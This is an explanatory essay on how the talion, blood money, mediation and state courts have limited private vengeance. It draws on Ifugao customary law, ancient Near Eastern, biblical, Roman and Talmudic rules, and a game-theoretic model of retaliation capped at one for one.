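# Lex talionis, blood money and state courts as limits on private vengeance

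## Why people take revenge, and what can limit it

Private vengeance is harm that a victim's side does to a wrongdoer, or to the wrongdoer's group, on its own authority. Where no police or courts exist, people rely on the fear of vengeance to protect their lives and property. When each act of vengeance provokes another, the result is a feud between groups, usually under shared rules about whom they may attack, when, and how the feud can end. Societies have found several ways to limit vengeance. The lex talionis, or talion, makes the penalty equal to the injury, as in an eye for an eye. Blood money lets a killer's side pay the victim's side in place of another death. State courts take over judgment, and usually punishment, from the victim's side.

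### The death of Lubbut

The Ifugao, who farm rice terraces in the mountains of northern Luzon in the Philippines, had no government, courts or police of their own when Spain and later the United States put garrisons among them. R. F. Barton, an American who lived there for eight years, recorded their customary law in *Ifugao Law* (1919). In one case, which began before the Spanish came, Kuyapi, from the district of Nagakaran, gave a slave child to a distant cousin, Guminigin of Baay, to sell in a neighbouring province. Guminigin sold the child for seven carabaos (water buffaloes), handed over five and kept two. Kuyapi later claimed that one of the two was his. Barton thought the claim was probably false, a pretext for a reprisal in a wider quarrel between the districts. When Guminigin's son refused to pay, people from Nagakaran carried off the son's daughter Ormaya, who was sixteen or seventeen.

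The Baay people then caught Kuyapi's son Lubbut and meant to hold him in a granary until Ormaya came back. The Spanish commander heard about this and sent for Lubbut. Ormaya's husband pleaded for him, and the commander promised to spare his life. Then a soldier said Lubbut had been carrying a gun that supposedly belonged to a Spanish corporal whom Nagakaran people had killed. On the road home, Ormaya's husband looked across the valley and saw a firing squad shoot Lubbut. He wept because he understood what the death could mean for his wife.

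Lubbut's kin at first blamed Baay. Custom in that area forbade men to kill most women, so the kin considered walling Ormaya up in a tomb to die of hunger and thirst. The women of the family wanted to kill her themselves, arguing that it would be no disgrace for them. Lubbut's father, Kuyapi, refused to allow it and guarded her for two or three nights. Meanwhile, a go-between investigated Lubbut's death and reported that the Baay people were not to blame. The kin let Ormaya live but raised her ransom because of the death. Her relatives needed five months to collect the five carabaos, twenty pigs, two gold beads and many spears, knives and funeral blankets. Barton records no action against the soldiers who had fired.

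### Deterrence and commitment

Killing Ormaya would not have brought Lubbut back, and it would have given Baay a death to avenge. Revenge nearly always fails to undo the original harm and puts the avenger at risk. The social theorist Jon Elster defined it as an attempt, at some cost or risk to oneself, to make people suffer because they have made one suffer. *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, 2013) starts from definitions like Elster's and proposes that the function of revenge is deterrence. Suppose an attacker gains 2 units of benefit by doing the victim 1 unit of harm. If the victim retaliates with more than 2 units of harm, the attacker ends up worse off than if he had not attacked. But this changes his future conduct only if he concludes that the victim would retaliate again. The same holds for onlookers who have not yet wronged anyone. A victim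 who avenges one wrong and lets the next pass gives them little reason to expect retaliation.

McCullough and colleagues go further and argue that natural selection shaped a mental system for this purpose, but their hypothesis concerns conditions that nobody can now observe. There is more direct support for the claim that expected retaliation restrains people. In a 1977 experiment that they describe, students could give what they believed were electric shocks to someone who had insulted their essays. Those who expected to change places afterwards gave weaker shocks. Bargaining games provide similar evidence. When one player divides a sum and the other has no say, the divider gives away about 28 percent on average. Typical offers rise to about 40 percent when the other player can refuse, which leaves both with nothing.

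Barton observed that if an Ifugao man left one debt uncollected or one insult unpunished, others would call him a coward at the next drinking feast, and in time he would become "the prey of his fellows".

If taking revenge would leave a victim worse off once the harm is done, a sensible attacker may doubt that a sensible victim will bother. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) explains how the economist Thomas Schelling's work on threats resolves this problem. A commitment device is anything that makes a threat or promise believable by making it hard not to carry out. For example, a general who burns the bridges behind his own army makes retreat impossible, and an enemy who sees the smoke may retreat instead. Another economist, Robert Frank, argued that passions such as rage act as commitment devices. Someone with a vindictive disposition is ready to harm those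 who have wronged him, even when doing so hurts him and he has nothing further to gain. Others leave him alone because they know he won't stop to ask whether revenge is still worthwhile.

Reed and DeScioli used an online game over one dollar to test whether looking angry makes a demand more believable. Each player made an offer to a woman who could refuse it, after reading her demand and watching a short video of her face. When she demanded 70 percent, which was hard to believe, players offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded an ordinary 50 percent, her expression made no difference. The woman was an actress working for the experimenters, so the result is evidence that people believe angry faces, but it doesn't show whether angry people keep their threats.

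In an Ifugao case with far more at stake, a rich man mocked a poor man's skin disease. The poor man demanded a large and valuable rice field as a fine and threatened to kill the rich man if he resisted. He said he knew the rich man's kin would then kill him, but he did not care because his life was miserable anyway. Barton reports that the poor man got the field and kept it, and that it enabled him to marry. His threat worked because everyone could see that he had little to lose.

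Piklud, another Ifugao, had paralysed legs. A neighbour with whom he had quarrelled called to him as one calls a dog. Piklud pretended not to notice, chatted about the drought, asked to look at the man's spear and stabbed him in the abdomen with it. He was at least as vindictive as the man with the skin disease, but he had hidden it, and vindictiveness cannot deter people who don't know about it. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (2021) uses mathematical modelling to reach a similar conclusion, that costly retaliation can evolve as a deterrent where others can observe past punishment at some cost.

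People also want to punish when punishment has no practical use. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) reports an experiment in which people could pay to punish someone who would never learn of the punishment, and so could not change their behaviour because of it. Victims and bystanders both often paid. The commitment account would predict this, since the threats of a person who punished only when it was useful would not be credible. It also means that the desire to punish will not stop just because deterrence is no longer needed.

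### Where private revenge goes wrong

An injured party who takes revenge judges his own case and has reasons to punish too harshly. A penalty that only cancels the wrongdoer's gain deters only if it is certain to follow, so anyone who expects some offenders to escape will want to punish the others more severely. The two sides also measure the wrong differently. Turner notes in *On Retaliation* that people who agree on proportion in principle may still disagree on whether to match the victim's loss or the wrongdoer's gain. Barton found that among the Ifugao, a killing that one family regarded as a righteous execution was to the other family a murder, usually a treacherous one, and called for an execution in return. Feuds between districts could go on almost without end for this reason.

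Vengeance can also fall on the wrong people, as it nearly did on Ormaya. It can provoke counter-punishment, which is retaliation by the punished against the punisher. *I Dare You to Punish Me* (2012), an experimental study of vendettas, notes that the punisher loses something by inflicting the penalty and may lose even more when the other side strikes back. An Ifugao accuser was seldom eager to kill the accused, since the dead man's kin would probably kill him in return.

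The fine for the same wrong could also depend on how much of a threat each side posed to the other. Ifugao fines varied with rank, and in one area each lower grade was a little more than half the next. Barton uses adultery to show how the grade was settled when a rich man wronged a poor one. The poor man might settle for the lowest fine after his relatives pointed out that they were in debt to the rich man's people, who could wipe them out in a fight. The two men might agree on the middle grade, which was usual around Kiangan. Or the poor man might show such fury that the rich man's relatives advised paying the highest.

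An avenger also can't be sure that his relatives will help him. A whole family benefits from a reputation for avenging its members, but the person who carries out the revenge bears the danger. Ifugao kin owed one another support, but beyond the third or fourth degree of kinship the duty was doubtful, and a man could privately decline to help as long as he did not openly oppose his side. A young man called Gumangan, who had broken off an engagement without paying the customary indemnity, led his kin to recover a buffalo that the girl's family had seized. They ran when they saw the size of the other party. Gumangan later gave an enormous feast, with six buffaloes, partly to secure a following, and the next time he confronted an opponent in a field, the opponent's men fled.

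Private revenge leaves many wrongs unpunished, because people are too afraid or poor to act or their relatives are reluctant to help. It also leads to far more killing than deterrence requires, because people are angry and disagree about who started the conflict. Measures that limit the excess killing may leave even more wrongs unpunished.

### Four things an institution can do

An institution can limit retaliation by setting the most that the victim's side may do. The talion is the best-known limit of this kind, and game theorists have modelled retaliation that stops at one for one. But setting a limit is not enough to stop a feud. The Ifugao also held that a life must be taken for a life, yet their feuds continued because the family that suffered the second death did not accept that this death had settled the matter.

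Payment can replace retaliation. The Ifugao had a fine for homicide in ten parts, some of them named for the dead man's eyes, belly and heart, which came to 975 pesos for a wealthy man of Kiangan. They used it mainly where the killer had not meant to kill, or had mistaken a companion for an enemy. For a deliberate killing, a self-respecting family would take payment only as an act of mercy. The victim's side does not have to give up its claim to violence in advance to receive such a payment. Turner observes that people may hold a right to retaliate without using it at once, and this unused right leads the other side to negotiate.

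A third party can also mediate, helping the two sides settle without being able to force them. The Ifugao go-between had no authority. He carried each side's evidence to the other, emphasizing its strong points. If the accused ran off or threatened to fight, the go-between might follow him into his house and sit before him, war-knife in hand, until he listened. If mediation failed, the go-between could declare a truce, usually of fourteen days, and had to avenge any breach of it. People related to both sides also helped mediate. During one armed quarrel over a field boundary, men related to both leaders shouted from a safe distance that if either leader killed the other, they would kill the survivor.

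Finally, an institution can take over punishment, so that officials pursue the wrongdoer whether or not the victim has weapons and relatives to retaliate with. The victim then depends on the officials to act. The Spanish garrison favoured the people of Kiangan district, which included Baay, and paid little attention to complaints against them. Kiangan debtors used this protection to leave their debts unpaid, which angered people in Nagakaran and led to the seizure of Ormaya.

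Adjudication is deciding who is in the wrong, and enforcement is making that decision take effect. A society can have one without the other. An Ifugao who denied a theft, for example, might have to lift a pebble out of boiling water. The next day the go-between would inspect his hand and pronounce him guilty if it had white, inflamed blisters. This unreliable test produced a verdict, but the accuser and his family still had to collect the fine themselves.

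The other distinction is between individual liability, where only the wrongdoer must answer for the wrong, and collective liability, where the wrongdoer's kin or group may also have to pay or suffer. Among the Ifugao, relatives were liable in proportion to how closely they were related to the wrongdoer, and a creditor could seize a rich man's goods to cover a poor kinsman's fine. According to Barton, the reasoning was that relatives were accomplices, because a family council approved nearly every killing. Collective liability gives kin a motive to restrain hot-tempered relatives, and it allows the injured side to seek redress even when the offender has fled or owns nothing. But it also harms people who did nothing, which gives their relatives a new grievance.

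### Hobbes and Weber

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), thought that only the last of the four remedies, a power strong enough to punish everyone, could work. He wrote that competition makes people fight for gain, distrust makes them fight for safety, and glory makes them fight for reputation. Fights over reputation can start from "a word, a smile, a different opinion". He also saw that revenge can deter, since a man who harms those who slight him makes an example for others. But where everyone protects himself this way, everyone has reason to fear everyone else. Hobbes concluded that without a common power to keep them all in awe, people live in a condition of war, which continues even when no one is fighting because each side knows the other is ready to fight. They escape it by submitting to such a power.

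Barton disagreed, at least about the Ifugao. He called their condition literal anarchy and judged that violence had never killed as large a share of them as of Americans. But he gives no count, had not seen the country before foreign rule, and also writes that feuds were almost as numerous as families. His impression is only a reason to doubt that life without a state must be constant slaughter. Historians of homicide have better evidence on what states changed.

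The standard definition of the state comes from the sociologist Max Weber. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he defined it by its means, because states have pursued every sort of end. A community is a state if it successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its borders. Weber said that many other groups, beginning with the kin group, once used force routinely, but that they may now use it only as far as the state permits. A state can therefore let a dead man's heirs demand the killer's execution, or pardon him for money, and still hold the monopoly, because the heirs act with its permission.

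People who take revenge decide who is guilty, set a penalty and carry it out. Their revenge also warns others and satisfies the injured. Lex talionis, blood money and state courts can be compared by which of these functions each took over and which it left with the victim.

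## Eye for an eye in Babylonian, biblical and Roman law

The talion appears in the laws of Hammurabi, king of Babylon, in three books of the Hebrew Bible, and in the Twelve Tables, Rome's first written laws. Under Mesopotamian laws older than Hammurabi's, people paid for injuries in silver. Konrad Schmid, in *The monetization and demonetization of the human body*, explains how the publication of these older laws from 1948 onwards discredited legal historians' earlier view that people had progressed from unlimited revenge to taking only an eye for an eye, and then to accepting money.

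### Payment before talion

The laws of Ur-Nammu, king of Ur, date from about 2100 BCE, and those of the city of Eshnunna from about 1770 BCE, some twenty years before Hammurabi's. The table compares their payments, in shekels of silver, with Hammurabi's penalties. A dash means that Schmid lists no penalty for that injury.

| Injury | Ur-Nammu | Eshnunna | Hammurabi, free victim | Hammurabi, commoner victim |
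|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | – | 60 | Offender's eye | 60 |
| Tooth | 2 | 30 | Offender's tooth | 20 |
| Nose | 40 | 60 | – | – |
| Broken bone | 60 | 20 (collarbone) | Offender's bone | 60 |
| Foot | 10 | 30 | – | – |
| Slap from an equal | – | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Unintended killing | – | 40 | 30 | 20 |

A day labourer in this period could earn about 6 shekels a year, so 60 shekels for an eye came to ten years' wages.

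Hammurabi's talion applied only between free men. A free man who put out another's eye lost his own (section 196), and the same rule applied to broken bones (section 197) and to the teeth of an equal (section 200). If he blinded a commoner he paid 60 shekels, and if he blinded another man's slave he paid half the slave's value. The penalty for attacking a superior was worse than the injury itself. A son who struck his father lost a hand (section 195), and a slave who slapped a free man lost an ear. Intention also mattered, since someone who wounded a man in a brawl could swear that he had not meant to and pay only the physician.

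Babylonian law could also punish an offender's child to match the victim's death. If a free man struck a free woman and she miscarried and died, his daughter was put to death. Kim's *Lex Talionis in Exod 21:22-25* compares this law with the biblical rule. The Jewish Encyclopedia's *Retaliation, or Lex Talionis* adds that if a careless builder's house fell and killed the owner's son, the builder's son was put to death. Deuteronomy 24:16, by contrast, forbids executing children for their fathers' crimes.

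For injuries between free men, Hammurabi's laws replaced the payments in older laws with mutilation. Schmid concludes that the talion grew out of the payment rules, as a harsher penalty that gave the free class extra protection. Fines had already risen between Ur-Nammu's laws and Eshnunna's, fifteenfold for a tooth and threefold for a foot. Inflation alone can't explain such uneven increases, and Schmid thinks the later penalties served to deter injuries as well as to compensate for them.

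This sequence is limited as evidence because the laws come from different cities and don't record what people did before anyone wrote laws down. Schmid himself warns against simply reversing the old story. A life for a life is also as old as payment for a limb, since the first of Ur-Nammu's laws required a killer to die. But the old story depends on money coming last, and the earliest surviving laws already include payment for injuries.

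### The biblical and Roman rules

Exodus 21 belongs to a law collection that Schmid dates to between the eighth and sixth centuries BCE. In verses 22–25, people fighting injure a pregnant woman, and she miscarries. If no further harm follows, the man responsible pays what her husband demands and the judges allow. If it does, he must "give life for life, eye for eye, tooth for tooth", and so on through a list that ends with a stripe for a stripe.

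This is an odd setting for a rule of literal maiming, because the woman is a bystander and nobody meant to hurt her. A few verses earlier, a man who injures another in a quarrel owes only the lost time and the cost of recovery, if the victim recovers. A few verses later, an owner who destroys a slave's eye or tooth must set the slave free. Schmid also points out that the Hebrew verb for "give" means "pay" wherever else this collection uses it for a penalty. He therefore takes the formula to mean that the offender pays the value of an eye, as set by a judge.

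Leviticus 24:19–20 is harder to read in this way. Whoever injures a neighbour must suffer the same injury, and two verses later one law is applied to everyone. *An Eye for an Eye or for Shekels* (2024) contrasts this with Hammurabi's laws, in which penalties depended on rank. The article concerns fragments of cuneiform law from the Canaanite city of Hazor, which suggest that the biblical authors need not have borrowed the talion from Babylon, since Canaan had its own legal tradition.

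Deuteronomy 19 applies the formula to false witnesses, so the penalty matches an injury that may never have happened. In the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' translation, a lying accuser suffers whatever he had planned for the accused, so that others will "hear and be afraid". The command "Do not show pity" comes next, followed by life for life and eye for eye.

The Roman rule dates from about 450 BCE. In Crawford's 1996 edition of the *Twelve Tables*, a man who has maimed part of another's body faces talion "unless he settles with him". Lesser injuries carried fixed penalties in asses, a bronze coin: 300 for breaking a free man's bone, 150 for a slave's, and 25 for any other injury.

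### A ceiling or a licence

Many modern readers understand the talion as a limit on revenge. *An Eye for an Eye* (2024), an essay on the biblical principle of proportionality, places it between annihilating an enemy and passively accepting aggression. The rule is usually contrasted with Lamech's boast in Genesis 4 that he killed a man for wounding him. Some ancient readers also understood it as a limit. In the Talmud, the school of Hezekiah teaches that the verse allows an eye for an eye, but not an eye and a life for an eye.

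An eye for an eye restrained vengeance if injured people would otherwise have killed their attackers, but it made punishment harsher if they would otherwise have accepted silver. For Babylonia, the only earlier practice recorded in the laws is payment, so Hammurabi's rule for free men looks more like permission, or an order, to maim. It also set no general limit on punishment, since a slave could lose an ear for a slap. Israel and Rome have no older written law to compare with, so the rule may have limited vengeance there, but this is not proved.

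Limiting retaliation to an equal injury requires someone to measure the injury. Aulus Gellius's *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation) records a second-century CE conversation about this problem. The philosopher Favorinus argued that nobody can break another person's limb in exactly the way his own was broken. If the avenger does more harm than he suffered, the offender gains a claim of his own, and the two could retaliate against each other forever. Favorinus also asked how anyone could repay an accidental injury in kind, since retaliation is deliberate. The jurist Sextus Caecilius replied that the lawmakers wanted the same violence used against the same part of the body, even if the resulting damage was not identical. He said they also wanted people to fear this punishment.

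Other texts fit a mandatory minimum better. A judge who must show no pity may not let the offender off lightly. Schmid cites a Greek law, attributed to the lawgiver Zaleukos, under which a man who put out an eye lost his own and could not offer a material substitute. A lawmaker would have little reason to forbid such substitutes unless people were using them or were likely to. The rule made the penalty the same for rich and poor, and it stopped victims from accepting money instead. None of the cases Schmid discusses includes a surviving record of a court blinding someone under such a rule.

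### Miller's bargain over an eye

William Ian Miller, a law professor who has spent much of his career on the Icelandic sagas, argues in *Eye for an Eye* that the talion raised the price of injuries. He illustrates this with an invented dialogue, which The Scholar's Stage reprints in *Vengeance As Justice*. A man who has gouged out another's eye offers him 25,000 shekels, the figure in an insurance schedule. The victim replies that he would never have sold his eye for so little. When the victim adds that the law lets him take the offender's eye instead, the offender immediately raises his offer to 5,000,000.

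Lawyers distinguish two ways of protecting something a person owns. A liability rule lets anyone take it and pay a price that a court sets afterwards, while a property rule requires the taker to agree a price with the owner first. Modern accident law protects eyes with a liability rule, because the parties can't bargain before an accident. Miller argues that the talion gets round this difficulty by substituting the offender's eye for the victim's. As soon as the offender destroys an eye, the victim acquires a right to one of the offender's, which the offender must buy back. A person about to lose an eye will value it much as the victim would have valued his own.

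The two can then settle for any sum between the least the victim would accept to spare the offender's eye and the most the offender would pay to keep it. The substitution is imperfect because an offender with little money can't pay much, however highly he values his sight, and a victim can get a high price only if people believe he would take the eye. The poor Ifugao who won a rice field by threatening to kill a rich man had made his threat credible.

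Miller's best evidence of practice comes from medieval Iceland. Norwegian merchants had cut off the hand of a man called Skæring, and both sides let a chieftain named Gudmund set the compensation. He and a kinsman set it at thirty hundreds, as much as some killers paid for a man's life, and the merchants protested. Gudmund then offered to pay Skæring the money himself. In return, he would choose a Norwegian of equal standing and chop off his hand, and the merchants could compensate their own man as cheaply as they liked. The merchants immediately paid the original award.

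The Roman rule on talion provided for a settlement, and Caecilius told Favorinus that nobody suffered talion unless he chose it instead. Lesser injuries carried a fixed fine, which inflation eventually made trivial. Gellius preserves a story about Lucius Veratius, who amused himself by slapping free men in the street while a slave followed with a purse and paid each of them 25 asses. No Babylonian or Israelite source tells a comparable story. Roman magistrates abandoned the fixed fine and appointed assessors to set the amount.

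Caecilius also said that if a defendant refused to settle and then refused to submit to the talion, the judge estimated the damage and fined him. This weakens Miller's case for Rome, because a defendant who knew this had no reason to pay more in a settlement than he expected the judge to charge. However, Caecilius was speaking six centuries after the Twelve Tables and may have been describing a later softening of the law.

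Miller concludes more broadly that life in such societies was expensive rather than cheap. This holds for people whose eyes the talion protected. In Hammurabi's Babylon a free man could demand an eye from his equal, but a commoner had to accept 60 shekels, so only the liability rule protected him. Jeffrie Murphy's 2006 review of *Eye for an Eye* highlights the link between talion and equal standing. By getting even, victims showed that they were worth as much as those who had wronged them, and people who lived by revenge condemned those who took too much. Murphy accepts this as a correction to philosophers who regard revenge as mere madness, but adds that the kind of equality involved still needs a defence.

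### Did anyone lose an eye?

Courts may never have applied the talion literally, and the formula may have stated a principle. Schmid notes that the Mesopotamian collections were probably products of scribal learning, full of unusual cases, and that judges did not have to follow them as modern judges follow a code. Only one document about a bodily injury survives from Old Babylonian times. In it, a man who had slapped another on the cheek had to pay 3⅓ shekels, far less than the 10 set at Eshnunna or the 60 that free men owed under Hammurabi's laws. The court either ignored the written amounts or treated them as maximums. But the written penalty for slapping an equal was always silver, so this case doesn't show whether anyone lost an eye for an eye.

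Kim argues that village elders in ancient Israel would have sought compensation rather than cut off an offender's hand. Most people lived in villages of 50 to 100 inhabitants who knew one another and needed everyone's labor. Cutting off a hand would have impoverished the offender's family without feeding the victim's, and the two families would have gone on meeting. Kim bases this partly on having lived in a farming village. It is a sensible guess about what elders would have wanted, but they couldn't always have got compensation, especially between clans that already hated each other.

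A few traces of literal talion survive. The Jewish Encyclopedia mentions a vague report that the Boethusians, a Jewish sect, taught it, but there is no sign that they ever had the power to carry it out. García-Hernández (2017), in *La ley romana del talión y su base correlativa*, quotes a more concrete line from the Roman statesman Cato, in which the nearest kinsman takes vengeance by talion if someone has maimed a limb or broken a bone. Cato may have meant the law of another Latin city, since Rome's Twelve Tables set a fine for broken bones. García-Hernández thinks that even in Rome the penalty only had to be comparable to the injury. The word *talio* comes from *talis*, "such", and a Roman lexicographer explained it as permission for a matching vengeance.

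The only evidence for the literal reading is one sentence about kinsmen. The payment reading is supported by one case of a slap and several hints in the laws, and the bargaining reading by a saga from a different period and the edge of another continent. The biblical rules on killing are more detailed about who was supposed to do what.

### The avenger of blood and the cities of refuge

The avenger of blood, in Hebrew *go'el*, was the dead person's next of kin and had the right and the duty to kill the murderer. In Numbers 35, God tells Moses to set aside six cities, three on each side of the Jordan, where killers can take refuge from the avenger. Resident foreigners can use them too.

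Deuteronomy 19 requires the Israelites to work out the distances and divide their land into three parts, each with a city where someone who has killed by accident can take refuge (Bible Gateway, 2019). In its example, a man is cutting wood with his neighbour when the head flies off his axe and kills the neighbour. If the city is too far away, the avenger might pursue the man "in a rage" and overtake him.

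The community then held a hearing. In the USCCB's *Numbers*, someone who killed with an iron tool, or with a stone or club capable of causing death, was a murderer. So was someone who killed by pushing the victim out of hatred or throwing something from an ambush. If there had been no enmity and no ambush, the community judged between the killer and the avenger and protected the killer. A death sentence required more than one witness.

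Cities of refuge did not protect murderers. Under Deuteronomy 19:12, the elders of a murderer's own town sent for him and handed him over to the avenger, a kinsman of the victim. The community now judged the case, but the kinsman still carried out the sentence. The rules don't quite agree on whether a trial had to come first. Under Numbers 35:12, a killer must stand trial before he is put to death, but under verse 19 the avenger is to kill a murderer on sight. An avenger who caught the killer before he reached the city would have had to decide for himself whether the killing was murder.

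An accidental killer was allowed to live but had to return to the city of refuge and stay there until the high priest died. If he left its bounds earlier, the avenger could kill him without incurring guilt. The city was therefore a place of exile as well as a shelter, and fear of the avenger kept people inside without guards. The dead person's family had to accept that the killer would live, but they did not have to meet him in the village. Neither family could choose when the exile ended, since that depended on the high priest's death.

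Numbers 35:31–32 forbids the Israelites to accept payment for a murderer's life or to let an accidental killer pay to leave his city of refuge early. The reason given is that bloodshed pollutes the land, and only the killer's own blood can cleanse it. Under this ban, a rich murderer could not buy his way out, and two families who wanted peace could not settle a murder by payment. Exodus 21 allows ransom in one case. If an ox known to gore killed someone after its owner had ignored a warning, the owner deserved to die, but he could redeem his life by paying whatever sum was imposed on him.

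The Jewish Encyclopedia argues that because the law banned ransom only for murder, payment must have been the ordinary remedy for lesser crimes, including injuries.

### How the rabbis turned an eye into money

The rabbis of the Babylonian Talmud made the same inference from Numbers in tractate Bava Kamma (folio 83b). Their law required anyone who injured another to pay for the lasting damage, the pain, the medical costs, the lost earnings and the humiliation. They offered a series of arguments to reconcile this with "an eye for an eye". Hadran's *Bava Kamma 84* gives the text of the next folio, where the discussion continues.

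Several of the arguments are about fairness, and the rabbis reject them all. One rabbi points out that the two eyes may differ in size. The others answer that a court executes a small man for killing a large one because it takes a life for a life, and that it could take sight for sight in the same way. Rabbi Shimon ben Yohai asks what a court could do to a blind man who blinds someone, given that Leviticus demands one law for all. The others reply that a court punishes where it can and lets the offender go where it can't. The sage Abaye worries that a weak man might die while the court is putting out his eye. They answer that the court could examine him first, as it does before a flogging.

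Two more arguments start from the payments for pain and medical costs. If the offender lost his own eye, he too would suffer and need a doctor, so there would seem to be no reason for him to pay for the victim's suffering and treatment. The reply is that people differ in how much pain they feel and how fast they heal, and the payment might cover the difference.

The arguments that survive depend on wording. The school of Rabbi Yishmael notes that Leviticus first commands that the same be done to the offender, then adds "so shall it be given unto him". The school reasons that the added phrase must have a purpose, and takes it to mean money because money is what people give. The school of Rabbi Hiyya reads "hand for hand" as something that passes from hand to hand, meaning money. Rav Ashi first compares the word "for" in "an eye for an eye" with "an ox for an ox", where the owner pays. The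 others object that this derives a rule about people from a rule about animals. He then finds the same word in the law requiring a man who rapes a young woman to pay her father fifty shekels, a law that concerns both a person and an injury.

The rejected arguments may seem better to a modern reader than the accepted ones, but the rabbis had already decided that the verse meant payment. When Rabbi Eliezer is quoted as saying that it means an actual eye, the Talmud asks how anyone could think so and looks for another meaning. Rav Ashi suggests that Eliezer was talking about how to set the compensation, which the court should base on how much less the offender, rather than the victim, would fetch as a slave with the same injury. This is close to Miller's idea that the offender pays for his own eye, except that the court fixes the sum, so the victim can't hold out for more as he can in Miller's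 bargain. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Kamma 84* treats the literal verse as an ideal that human judges can only approximate, and recalls the rule that an offender who has paid is not forgiven until he asks the victim for forgiveness.

Setting the payment for an injury could also cause offence. When a donkey severed a child's hand, the judge sent officers to appraise the child as if he were a slave. The father refused because the appraisal would demean his son, and he promised to compensate the boy himself.

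In another case an ox had chewed a child's hand, and the judge Rava also ordered an appraisal. His colleagues reminded him that courts in Babylonia had no ordained judges and could not collect such payments. Rava answered that the figure would still be useful, because if the injured side seized property of that value from the person responsible, the court would not make them give it back.

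## A model of retaliation capped at one for one

Under an eye-for-an-eye rule, victims know how much they may retaliate and attackers know what to expect. An attacker who expects to suffer exactly what he inflicts may decide to inflict less. In *Revenge and Retaliation*, Fon and Parisi use a small game-theoretic model to work out how much less he would inflict.

### Harm without a rule

Two sides can each harm the other. Side 1 chooses a level of harm s₁ and side 2 a level s₂, anywhere from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst it can do). Their payoffs are:

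P₁ = −a·s₂² + b·s₁

P₂ = −a·s₁² + c·s₂

The first term is what a side loses from the harm it suffers. This loss grows with the square of the harm, so doubling the harm quadruples the loss. The second term is what a side gains from doing harm, such as loot, satisfaction or honour. Fon and Parisi assume that 0 < c < b < a. Side 1 gains more than side 2 from each unit of harm because it is stronger or more aggressive. All-out fighting leaves both sides worse off than peace.

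Let a = 1, b = 0.8 and c = 0.6, and suppose the stronger side moves first. Whatever the stronger side does, the weaker side gains 0.6 for each unit of harm it does in return, so it does the maximum of 1. The stronger side foresees that holding back would not soften the reply, so it also does the maximum. The stronger side ends with 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and the weaker with 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, a total of −0.6. The outcome is the same if the weaker side moves first or both move at once.

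Adding the two payoffs and grouping the terms by who does the harm gives (b·s₁ − a·s₁²) + (c·s₂ − a·s₂²). Each bracket is largest when the victim's loss from a little more harm equals the attacker's gain. This happens at s₁ = b/2a = 0.4 for the stronger side and s₂ = c/2a = 0.3 for the weaker, which gives the highest possible total, 0.25.

This optimum includes some violence because Fon and Parisi count an attacker's gain as a gain to society, and because a very small injury does its victim almost no harm in their model. Peace would give both sides a payoff of 0, so the model ranks a little fighting above none. Readers who don't count an attacker's gain as a benefit can instead compare the rules by how much harm each leads to.

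### What the cap changes

Suppose that a victim may do no more harm than he suffered. He still gains by retaliating, so he does all the harm the rule allows, and s₂ = s₁. The first attacker therefore chooses a single level of harm, s, for both sides, and he now suffers less if he holds back. If the stronger side attacks first, it gets b·s − a·s², which is largest at s = b/2a = 0.4.

If the weaker side attacks first, it chooses c/2a = 0.3. The total is 0.24 in both cases, just short of the optimum, because the cap makes the two sides do equal harm even though they gain unequally from it. Two sides with equal gains would reach the optimum exactly.

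Fon and Parisi compare the cap with a regime in which the victim retaliates as he sees fit, but if he goes too far, the original attacker may inflict the difference on him. In this model the exchange ends with that correction, although Favorinus feared that such claims would never end. Suppose the weaker side attacks at 0.3. The stronger side replies at 0.4, the level it prefers even though it will suffer the same amount in total, and the weaker side then adds 0.1 to get even.

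| Rule | Harm by stronger side | Harm by weaker side | Stronger side's payoff | Weaker side's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Cap, stronger side attacks first | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Cap, weaker side attacks first | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Later correction, either side first | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Optimum | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

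Under the cap, whoever attacks first does slightly better because the attacker sets the level of harm. Under later correction, the stronger side sets it, no matter who attacked first. Moving from correction to a cap therefore helps the weaker side when it attacks first and otherwise makes no difference. Since the total stays the same, Fon and Parisi suggest that societies adopted the cap because of who gained from it, not because it reduced waste.

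The cap can also encourage a weak side to start a fight. If c is lowered to 0.3, the weaker side gains less than half as much from harm as the stronger side does. Under later correction, an attack would leave the weaker side with −0.04, so it would do better to keep the peace. Under the cap, it can attack at 0.15, suffer only 0.15 in return and end up about 0.02 ahead.

Enforcing a cap also requires someone to be present to stop the avenger from going too far, whereas later correction requires only that someone judge the retaliation once it is over.

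### Assumptions behind the result

Victims in the model gain from retaliating. If the weaker side gained nothing from retaliation and lost even a little by it, it would not retaliate. The stronger side would then raise its attack to 1, gaining 0.8 and leaving its victim with −1, and the cap would make no difference. A cap on revenge therefore works only if victims are disposed to take the revenge it limits. Fon and Parisi think some societies made revenge a duty because avengers often lose by it and each relative may leave it to the others.

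Both sides also know exactly how much harm each has done. Fon and Parisi measure harm objectively, so the loss of one arm equals the loss of another, whatever the arm was worth to its owner.

Finally, the game under the cap has only two moves, so the first attacker cannot avenge the retaliation, although in a real feud he might well do so.

### When the second blow is not the last

Suppose two sides keep retaliating against each other, and each act of retaliation does m times as much harm as the one before it. If the first injury does h units of harm, the total harm is h + m·h + m²·h and so on. When m is below 1, each act does less harm than the last, and the total approaches h/(1 − m). For a first injury of 10 units, the total approaches 20 if m is 0.5 and 100 if m is 0.9.

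When m is above 1, each blow is heavier than the last. *Deterrence of Wrongdoing in Ancient Law*, by Parisi, Pi and colleagues, regards this as the great danger of unrestricted revenge, since the original offender may treat an excessive reply as a new offence, and credits the talion with removing that danger. When m is exactly 1, the blows stop growing, but each side keeps injuring the other by the same amount, so the total injury rises without limit.

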